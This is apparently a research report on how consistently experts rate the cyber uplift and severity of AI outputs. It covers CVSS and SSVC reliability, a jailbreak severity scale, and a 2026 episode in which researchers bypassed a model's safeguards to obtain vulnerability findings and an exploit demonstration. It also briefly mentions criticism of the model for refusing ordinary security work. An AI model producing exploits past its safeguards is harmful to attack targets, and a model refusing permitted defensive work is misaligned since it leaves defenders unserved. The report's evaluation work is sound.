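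The paper doesn't report kappa because one category was much more common than the other. That makes the 82 percent agreement hard to interpret. If the experts had used both labels equally often, kappa would be 0.64. If each had used the more common label for 80 percent of responses, it would be 0.44, and at 90 percent it would be zero.

Experts may agree less on practicality because it is harder to judge how useful a harmful response is than whether it is harmful. But the gap is only seven responses out of 100, which could be due to chance. Agreement on harm in general may also differ from agreement on cyber harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which compares automated safety judges, found that one judge flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks than the others did, but more responses about chemical weapons.

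### Security advisories and risk rankings

Security researchers can agree well when they sort technical reports into published categories. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied public advisories about flaws in software that uses language models. Two of them independently sorted 100 advisories into ten risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks. An advisory could belong to several categories, and one that fit none went under "miscellaneous". Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 by kappa and 0.95 by AC1.

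We would expect this gap between the two statistics if most categories don't apply to most advisories. Suppose each category was a separate yes-or-no decision, the study pooled all the decisions, and both authors said "yes" equally often. The two values then imply that the authors agreed on about 96 percent of decisions and said "yes" to about one in ten. When one author assigned a category, the other also assigned it about 78 percent of the time.

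This task differs greatly from judging uplift. The advisories describe software flaws rather than AI outputs, and a rater doesn't have to know what an attacker could do without the model. Both raters also used a detailed guideline that their own team had written. Two experts judging uplift would therefore probably reach a lower kappa than these raters' 0.76.

Researchers can use incident data to check whether experts are right about which threats matter. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of 20 risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. For the 17 risks that the incident data could measure, weighted kappa was 0.20 (90 percent interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the two rankings may agree no better than chance. Experts ranked the use of language models as weapons 17th, while it ranked 8th in the incident data,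 although the uncertainty ranges for the two positions overlap. Incident counts are also an imperfect standard, because they leave out attacks that nobody detected or reported.

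## Why experts disagree about uplift

Clearer instructions can remove some disagreement between experts, as they did when annotators rescored web attack payloads using a fixed description of each score. But a company can only write instructions for questions it has already answered. Experts who judge uplift also disagree about facts nobody has checked, and about how much risk to accept to help defenders.

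In one example from Linder and colleagues, a user asks a model to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. Suppose the model lists several flaws, and several experts have to judge how much the list would help an attacker.

### What instructions can settle

The experts don't know who sent the request. It could come from a developer checking the code before a release or from an intruder who has just stolen it, and an expert who pictures the intruder will probably give a higher rating. The user may state a purpose, but attackers can lie. Linder and colleagues describe two requests to copy files, probably containing passwords, from cloud storage and then erase the activity logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other. The experts at Irregular therefore ignored any stated purpose and labeled the technical content.

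A rule like this removes the disagreement because raters all set aside the question of who is asking, but they still don't know the answer. An output gets the same label whether an authorized tester or a thief requested it. If a company has verified a group of users, it can tell raters to assume that a member of that group is asking, but the labels then apply only to those users.

The experts may also be assuming different attackers and tools. The list might save a novice weeks of work but save an expert with a good scanner only a few minutes. Instructions can specify the attacker, the tools and the date. For example, raters could judge how much the reply adds for someone with two years of experience who can use every scanner and model on sale on June 1. They would still have to find out what those tools can do, but they could look that up or test it.

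Experts may disagree because some judge only the reply, while others judge the attack it could be part of. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example of an attack split into harmless-looking requests. A company can tell raters whether to judge the reply, the session or everything an account has done, but it must then show them all of that material. A single reply can also help with several attacks. Irregular's rule is to record the reply's highest contribution to any reasonable attack, which rules out averaging, but raters must still decide which attacks are reasonable.

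### What needs a test or a decision

The flaws on the list may not exist. An expert who believes the list will see more uplift than one who suspects that half the flaws are false alarms, and better instructions cannot settle which of them is right. Irregular avoids this problem by assuming that the answer is complete and correct. That assumption works for deciding which requests to refuse, but a company that wants to know what its model can do has to check the flaws or run the code.

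Experts can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what to allow. They might all accept that the list would save one skilled attacker a week and a thousand defenders a day each. Linder and colleagues argue that a small share of attacks, often by highly capable groups, causes most of the damage, while the value to defenders builds up across many ordinary users. An expert who thinks mainly about the worst attack will want to block more outputs than an expert who focuses on the typical user.

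A company can decide in its instructions how disputed cases should be labeled, and raters who follow them will then agree more often. Their kappa would show that they can apply the policy, but some of them might still think the policy is wrong.

### Irregular's five dimensions

Asking about attack and defense separately makes this kind of disagreement easier to find. Irregular's experts gave each request five labels.

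| Dimension | What the expert estimates | Categories, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer would demonstrate | Non-expert; apprentice; practitioner; expert |
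| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, describes only three levels for each dimension. Anyone who later reports a kappa for this framework should say which version the raters used, because merging categories can raise kappa.

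Linder and colleagues estimate a reply's value to an attacker from how much it raises the chance of a successful attack and how much damage that attack would do. They use contribution and complexity to estimate the change in likelihood, and risk to estimate the damage. They estimate the reply's value to defenders from defensive benefit and frequency. Complexity matters to defenders too, because an expert-level answer lets less skilled people protect their systems.

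The extra dimensions can separate requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make software start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Three established frameworks for describing attacks put both requests in the same category. Under Irregular's labels, the two answers have the same contribution and defensive benefit, but the Windows answer is apprentice-level, low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, while the Cisco answer is expert-level, medium-risk and quite uncommon.

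The paper illustrates the contribution scale with four versions of the codebase request.

| What the user asks for | Contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a private codebase for syntax errors and unused imports | None or almost none | The task has no offensive use |
| Scan it for common security vulnerabilities | Minimal | The attacker learns of flaws but gets no exploit |
| Scan it for vulnerabilities and write an exploit for any that turn up | Meaningful | The model does the main technical work, but steps remain |
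| Do all of this, then find targets online and run the exploit against them | Full or near-full automation | The user has little left to do |

Experts would probably agree about the first and last versions. The second and third are harder to tell apart, because many real replies fall between a list of flaws and a finished exploit. A model might explain how someone could trigger a flaw, or write a short program that triggers it so a developer can check a patch. One expert could see that program as a test and another as an exploit.

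The label in the table rises with every addition, but the value to defenders doesn't necessarily fall at the same rate. A working exploit can show a company that a flaw is real and urgent, while running it against strangers' systems has hardly any defensive use. Missing context therefore matters most in the middle of the scale, where either an attacker or a defender could plausibly make the same request.

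Linder and colleagues also show how one set of labels can lead to different decisions. They consider a request to stop a network monitor from raising alerts about traffic to certain addresses, and label the request as a minimal contribution with medium risk and moderate defensive benefit. The most permissive of their three example policies allows it and the other two refuse it. Two experts who disagreed about this request could compare their five labels, and if the labels matched, their disagreement would be about policy.

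### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026, a dispute that combined these kinds of disagreement took Anthropic's most capable models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. In their tests, Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On June 11, during a call with White House officials about another subject, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke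 that day.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

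By June 15, about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and executives at the security companies Sophos and Veracode.

### Disagreement about the outputs

Anthropic first said, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. After fuller testing, it reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed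 only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards block as part of their safety margin.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic sent it to her for comment. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the code as scripts for testing patches and says people had to do part of the work by hand. Anthropic calls it a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. On Irregular's scale, a patch test might count as a minimal contribution and an exploit as a meaningful one. Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree about whether anyone bypassed the safeguards. She says no one did, because defenders need exactly this help, while Anthropic says the safeguards should have blocked it even though it was probably harmless.

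Stamos focused on Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", which is code that shows a flaw is real. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says such code can serve as a blueprint for attackers and also helps security teams protect their systems. This is the usual dual-use problem, and running the code would not resolve it.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, made the fullest public argument for their position. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks argues that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the wrong people gain access to Mythos. New Kerala (2026) reports that Sacks also found it hard to understand how Anthropic could promote Mythos as a "cyberweapon" and then say that a bypass wasn't serious.

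Sacks was judging what the bypass might unlock, whereas Anthropic compared what it had unlocked in Amazon's tests. If Haiku can write the same demonstration, that demonstration gave an attacker almost no uplift over existing models. The result doesn't show how Fable would perform with the bypass on unfamiliar code with difficult flaws. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Stamos similarly said that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel and have it find every security bug. An evaluator could check both statements by giving the same difficult code to several weaker models and to Fable with the bypass.

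The parties also used different comparisons. Anthropic and the signatories asked what Fable added to other current models. Jassy, according to Herrera and Nolan, told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern, including those from other companies. Both views can be right, because Fable may add nothing beyond what GPT-5.5 offers while both models add a great deal to what attackers had two years earlier. The open letter supports this reading. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories write that AI has been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year".

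The 100 signatures are weak evidence of how often experts would agree about the outputs. Moussouris believed no other outside expert had read the paper, and she says her colleagues signed without seeing it. The signers were supporting a shared position, not independently labeling the same items, and an open letter leaves out the experts who declined to sign.

### Disagreement about the response

An expert could accept Anthropic's account of the outputs and still support the controls. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that Lutnick's order cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected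 that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this suspicion in their talks about the bypass and the controls. If the suspicion was an important reason for the order, even perfect agreement about Fable's outputs would not have settled whether the controls were justified.

An expert could also consider the outputs harmful and still oppose the controls. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people use, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It said that applying that standard consistently would stop nearly all new releases. This objection to the rule doesn't depend on whether Amazon's examples were harmless. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export limits on frontier models may sometimes be justified but should follow a transparent process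 with consistent standards.

The signatories gave more weight to what defenders would lose. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which said that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had helped its team find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox. This is good evidence of defensive value, but Mythos Preview had fewer safeguards than Fable, which users were already criticizing for refusing ordinary security work.

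### Interests and missing evidence

Every party had a reason to prefer its own reading. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public, so the shutdown threatened its business. The administration had been fighting the company over military uses of its models and had labeled it a supply chain risk, though Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the order. Many signatories build or sell security products, and some used these models in their work. Moussouris's company helps clients manage vulnerabilities, but she also sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

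Amazon's position is harder to interpret. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the controls damaged the company. It was also one of the first partners to use Mythos for defense. Jassy's warning is therefore unlikely to have been an attempt to hurt Anthropic, but Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls to follow. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

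Neither Amazon nor the government seems to have published the paper or a technical explanation of why the outputs were dangerous. The government may have had other evidence, since CyberScoop mentions a second researcher who claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. The public record therefore contains detailed judgments from Anthropic and from an expert it had consulted, but only general statements from the other side. It can't show how independent experts would have labeled the outputs.

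The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. His statement doesn't make clear whether officials had come to see the original outputs as harmless. In September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Anthropic still described the outputs as routine when it announced the new safeguards, and it began drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

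## How consistently security experts score severity

According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modeled its draft scale for jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws. Researchers have tested whether different people give the same flaw the same rating. Their results are the closest human comparison for judgments of uplift, because the people who score severity are security professionals answering fixed questions about what an attacker could do. But severity differs from uplift, since a flaw can be severe even if every attacker already has a tool for it.

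### CVSS scores

An analyst who scores a flaw with CVSS chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe the conditions for an attack, such as where the attacker has to be (Attack Vector) and whether another person has to do something first (User Interaction). A fifth, Scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component's security boundary. The last three cover losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula converts these values to a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as medium severity, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. FIRST, the organization that maintains CVSS, intends a flaw to get the same score no matter who scores it.

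Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. The researchers asked experienced users which metrics caused arguments, and chose Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They split the participants into two groups, and each person scored four flaws of common types using CVSS version 3.1. For most of these flaws, FIRST's published examples show which value is correct.

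| Metric | Flaw | What participants chose | Correct value | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | Network 70%, local 30% | Network | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local 60%, network 40% | Local | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector | Interception of an app's traffic | Network 60%, adjacent network nearly 30% | Network | 0.75 |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required 76% | Required | 0.25 |
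| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required 58% | Required | 0.02 |
| Scope | Five flaws | Unchanged about 60%, changed about 40% | Changed for two, unchanged for three | 0.04–0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the variance of the ratings with the variance expected if people picked values at random. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the two variances are equal. For a metric with two values, a 60/40 split has a variance of 0.24 and random choice has a variance of 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 0.04. Two participants picked at random would have agreed about Scope only 52 percent of the time.

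The Finn's coefficient of 0.75 for intercepted traffic is misleading because it treats the values as evenly spaced, with "adjacent network" one step from "network" and "local" two. The CVSS formula weights network at 0.85, adjacent network at 0.62 and local at 0.55, so choosing "adjacent network" instead of "network" changes the score almost as much as choosing "local" does.

Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a malicious link, which most participants counted as user interaction. In the stored kind, the code runs for everyone who opens the affected page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as user interaction, but 42 percent of participants disagreed or didn't know. Better instructions could fix that, although FIRST's examples already covered this case.

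Participants did worse on Scope than the low coefficients suggest. About 40 percent chose "changed" both for the two cross-site scripting flaws, where it was correct, and for the other three flaws, where it was wrong. Their sensitivity to changed scope was therefore about 40 percent and their specificity about 60 percent, which is no better than guessing. One participant said that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Asking more people wouldn't have helped, because the majority was wrong about both scripting flaws.

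Disagreements about single metrics can change the final severity. Suppose everyone agrees that a stored cross-site scripting flaw is easy to attack over the network, needs no account, and causes a low loss of confidentiality and integrity but no loss of availability. The CVSS 3.1 formula then gives these scores:

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 6.1 |
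| No user interaction | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The official values give a score of 6.1, which is medium severity. If people chose the two values independently, in the proportions from the survey, 23 percent would choose both official values, and about one in six would rate the flaw as high severity.

Wunder and colleagues chose these three metrics because users argued about them, so the metrics may not be typical of CVSS. However, they left out the other five partly because those depend more on how an organization uses the software. Participants complained of missing context in free-text comments 67 times for the three impact metrics among those five, compared with 9 times for Scope. Complete scores could therefore vary even more than the table implies.

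### The same analyst, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues invited participants back after nine months, and 59 of them rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of these people, 68 percent changed their severity rating for at least one of the two repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed, and the share ranged from 34 percent for one flaw to 56 percent for another.

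Ratings rose 27 times and fell 24 times, so the participants had not simply become stricter. The changes also don't seem to come from a careless minority. If each person's two ratings had changed independently of each other, we would expect about 68 percent of people to change at least one.

The researchers had picked difficult cases for this follow-up. Two of the four were flaws that participants had scored less consistently in the first survey. The other two were missing protections that cause no damage by themselves, and some participants said CVSS shouldn't be used for them. A small change in score, such as from 6.9 to 7.0, can also change the severity rating. Even so, a company that has one expert label each output should expect some labels to change if the same expert reads the outputs again. It could measure how often this happens, with little extra work, by putting old items back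 into the queue.

### Experience and instructions

On average, participants in one group chose the correct value for 2.7 of the 5 metrics the researchers graded, and participants in the other group did so for 3.2 of 5. People who had used CVSS for longer did no better. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did somewhat better, and the best predictor of accuracy was how many of seven questions about those documents a person answered correctly. About 30 percent of participants had never read the documents. The median scoring time was five minutes.

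Together, the personal factors explained only 12 percent of the variation in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes more from CVSS than from the people using it. This evidence is limited because each person's accuracy was based on just five answers, so luck would produce much of the variation and could hide a real effect of experience. An earlier study by Allodi and colleagues did find that more experienced people scored more accurately.

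A formula doesn't stop people from relying on their overall impression. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and chose "physical" as the attack vector to get one. Someone who works backward will look consistent if we compare final scores, but their individual answers will mean little. The same could happen if raters first decide that an output is dangerous and then fill in the dimensions of uplift to match.

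FIRST released version 4 of CVSS in November 2023. It drops the Scope metric and divides user interaction into passive and active. Opening a page that contains stored malicious code counts as passive. These changes address two of the worst disagreements in the survey, but the survey predates them, so it can't show whether people now agree more.

### Decision trees

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and companies handle newly found flaws, developed an alternative to CVSS called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst using SSVC answers questions in a decision tree rather than calculating a score, and arrives at one of four priorities, from deferring work on the flaw to acting immediately. Suppliers, who write patches, use a different tree from deployers, who install them.

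CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a pilot in which six analysts judged nine flaws in both roles. Five of them had written SSVC, and the sixth had not seen it before. All six used the same information sheet for each flaw, because people in earlier trials had often disagreed about the scenario itself. They recorded their decisions independently and then met to discuss the differences.

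| Decision | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between two analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is there a public exploit or an active attack? | 0.81 | 1 of 2 steps |
| Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control? | 0.68 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure: how easily can attackers reach the system? | 0.48 | 1 of 2 |
| Portfolio value: how much does the product matter to its supplier? | 0.26 | 1 of 1 |
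| Mission impact: how badly would an attack disrupt the organization? | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Safety impact: how much physical or other harm could follow? | 0.12 | 2 of 4 |
| Final priority for suppliers | 0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| Final priority for deployers | 0.30 | 2 of 3 |

The analysts agreed most about exploitation, which they could mostly find on the information sheet. They agreed least about consequences, where they had to imagine how an organization would cope. CERT/CC warns against comparing kappas for questions with different numbers of options, and both questions about consequences had five. But the number of options can't fully explain the differences, because technical impact and portfolio value had two options each and their kappas were 0.68 and 0.26.

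Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the options, so it counts neighboring priorities as complete disagreement. Analysts in the supplier role never differed by more than one step. Some one-step differences matter more than others, and one could be the difference between fixing a flaw in the next regular update and making a special release.

It's hard to say whether analysts elsewhere would agree more or less. Like Irregular's experts, the authors had designed the scheme together, which probably raised their agreement. The one newcomer exposed two of their shared assumptions. CERT/CC calculated kappa after the discussion meeting, but the record contained both the analysts' first decisions and their changes, and CERT/CC doesn't specify which set it used. If it used the revised set, agreement before the meeting was probably lower. All of the values are rough because they are based on only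 nine flaws.

CERT/CC made about ten changes in response. It replaced the portfolio value question, which it saw no clear way to fix, with one about how useful the flaw is to an attacker. It clarified what counts as total control and as a proof of concept. For safety and mission impact, it added advice on gathering information, because the analysts had started from very different background assumptions. It also moved exploitation to the start of the tree. CERT/CC did not test agreement again after these changes, so the pilot can't show whether they improved it.

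The US government has since adopted SSVC. According to Resilient Cyber, a federal directive replaced patching deadlines based on CVSS because CVSS doesn't consider whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. This reasoning doesn't address how well analysts agree, but it does favor the question on which CERT/CC's analysts agreed most.

Judging uplift involves both kinds of question. Raters can check whether a public scanner can already find a flaw, as they can with exploitation. Estimating how much a new exploit would help a particular kind of attacker is closer to judging mission impact, because raters have to imagine the attacker and a plan. The pilot suggests that raters should record these two judgments separately, so that agreement on the first doesn't hide disagreement on the second.

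### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in which uplift is one part of the severity score. The scale is for rating jailbreaks, the techniques used to get past a model's safeguards, rather than single outputs. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up, and misuse would be severe |
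| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

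*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes clear cases at both ends of Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic puts a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks at level 4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials at level 0. Raters would probably agree about both, so we can learn little from these examples about how they would rate the cases in between.

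### A zero on capability gain

If a rater gives capability gain a score of 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. This makes sense because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is harmless, however easy it is to use. But the rule also makes the difference between 0 and 1 matter far more than any other difference on the scale.

Suppose two raters assess a public jailbreak that works on the first try for many kinds of attack. The first thinks existing scanners can do everything the jailbroken model did, and scores capability gain 0. The second thinks the model saved the attacker a little time, and scores it 1. If the other three axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the second rater's total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 13 out of 16. The first rater, having scored capability gain 0, doesn't add up the other scores. If the two had scored capability gain 1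 and 2 instead, their totals would have been 13 and 14.

Adding the scores causes this jump. If the scale multiplied capability gain by the sum of the other three, a 0 would still give 0, but a 1 would give the second rater 12 out of 48, or 25 percent of the maximum instead of 81 percent.

Adding the scores together can also rank jailbreaks in a questionable order. A secret technique that produces expert-level attacks on a single vulnerability might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability. Its total of 6 would be less than half that of the public jailbreak with hardly any uplift. Anthropic allows for this by letting reviewers raise the final level, for instance if the technique has revealed a new, critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak combines dangerously with others.

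However, reviewers can only raise the level when a total is too low, not lower it when a total is too high, so random errors by raters will tend to push final levels up. In the CVSS follow-up, changes went up and down about equally often. If the same happened here, the rule would keep the upward errors and remove some of the downward ones. A company may prefer to err in that direction, but a rise in average levels would not prove that jailbreaks are getting worse.

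### A moving baseline

In Anthropic's Log4Shell examples, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe. The same jailbreak today would score 0 for capability gain, so the zero rule would put it at level 0.

The December 2021 and present-day cases are both easy to rate, but there may be a period in between when only some scanners detect a new flaw. A rater who knows only the scanners that don't yet detect it would still see a gain. Whether a rater gives a 0 or a 1 would then depend on which products they had used recently. The parties to the Fable 5 dispute disagreed about much the same question.

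This also complicates tests of consistency. FIRST defines the basic CVSS score as constant over time, so if an analyst changes it nine months later with no new information, at least one of the two scores is wrong. On Anthropic's scale, both could be right because the correct score can change over time. To separate rater error from real change, a study would have to fix the date and list the tools available to the attacker, much as CERT/CC gave its analysts a common information sheet. It should also report how often raters agree that capability gain is 0, since an average over all four axes could hide disagreement on that one.

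Anthropic published the draft without such a test. It invited comments and opened a program for researchers to submit jailbreaks, which could serve as test items. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style ratings for jailbreaks, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI systems.

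Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should maintain any common scale, because AI companies would otherwise be rating failures of their own products. It suggests OWASP, though the article's author is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project. It also argues that ratings should reflect where the model is used, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems. That would make the ratings more relevant, but raters would have to answer the kind of question on which CERT/CC's analysts agreed least.

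## Agreement in clinical diagnosis and content coding

Psychiatrists were studying agreement between raters long before anyone scored software flaws. Fleiss, Cohen and two colleagues developed one form of kappa to measure how well psychiatrists agree on diagnoses. Diagnosing a patient resembles labeling uplift in some ways. In both, experts apply written criteria to incomplete evidence and usually have no test that could show which of them is right. Clinical researchers have measured agreement in several ways, and the differences between their results help explain what raises or lowers it.

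### Separate interviews with the same patient

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the criteria for each disorder. Before the fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013, researchers tested draft criteria at eleven academic centers in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the results. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient, between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither clinician knew of any earlier diagnosis. Both interviewed as they normally would and then filled in a computerized checklist of symptoms.

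| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa, all sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.48 | 0.18, 0.76 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
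| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One site |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

In Houston, kappa was 0.69 for PTSD but 0.25 for major depression. The same pool of clinicians assessed the same 264 patients for both disorders, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap.

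As calculated in these trials, kappa is the probability that one clinician diagnoses a disorder when the other has, minus the probability when the other has not. If clinicians diagnose the disorder in a share P of patients, the first probability is κ + P(1 − κ) and the second is P(1 − κ). In Houston, a patient whom one clinician diagnosed with PTSD had an 82 percent chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other, compared with 13 percent for a patient whom the first clinician did not diagnose with it. For depression, the chances were 52 and 27 percent.

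Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients who had several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, so they agree only on PTSD. The third edition, DSM-III, avoided this with a strict order of precedence, in which a diagnosis of major depression, for example, ruled out a separate diagnosis of generalized anxiety. Later editions loosened that order because it discarded useful information about patients.

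An AI output can also belong to several categories. A single answer might explain a flaw, include a script that scans for it, and suggest a patch. If the instructions don't say whether to record every category that applies or only the most serious one, two experts who understand the answer the same way can still label it differently. A rule to record only the most serious category would probably help, but the company would then have no record of the others.

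David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, gave another reason for the low scores. He told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the two clinicians may have seen the patient in different states. This reason doesn't apply to saved AI outputs, because they don't change between readings.

Agreement also varied widely between sites. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Clinicians diagnosed it in about a quarter of patients at both sites, so the prevalence paradox can't explain the difference, and the combined figure of 0.56 describes neither site well. For a new childhood diagnosis, disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, kappa was 0.49 at a site that saw mostly inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites that saw mostly outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that clinicians can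 recognize the disorder more reliably when it is severe and they have observed the patient for longer. An AI company that measures agreement within one team, on one kind of traffic, should be cautious about assuming that another team would be as reliable.

### How much agreement is enough

The people running the trials had set their standards in January 2012, before they had results. Helena Kraemer and colleagues wrote in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They based these standards on other areas of medicine in which two doctors had separately examined the same patient. Kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for recognizing anemia from the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for diagnosing skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

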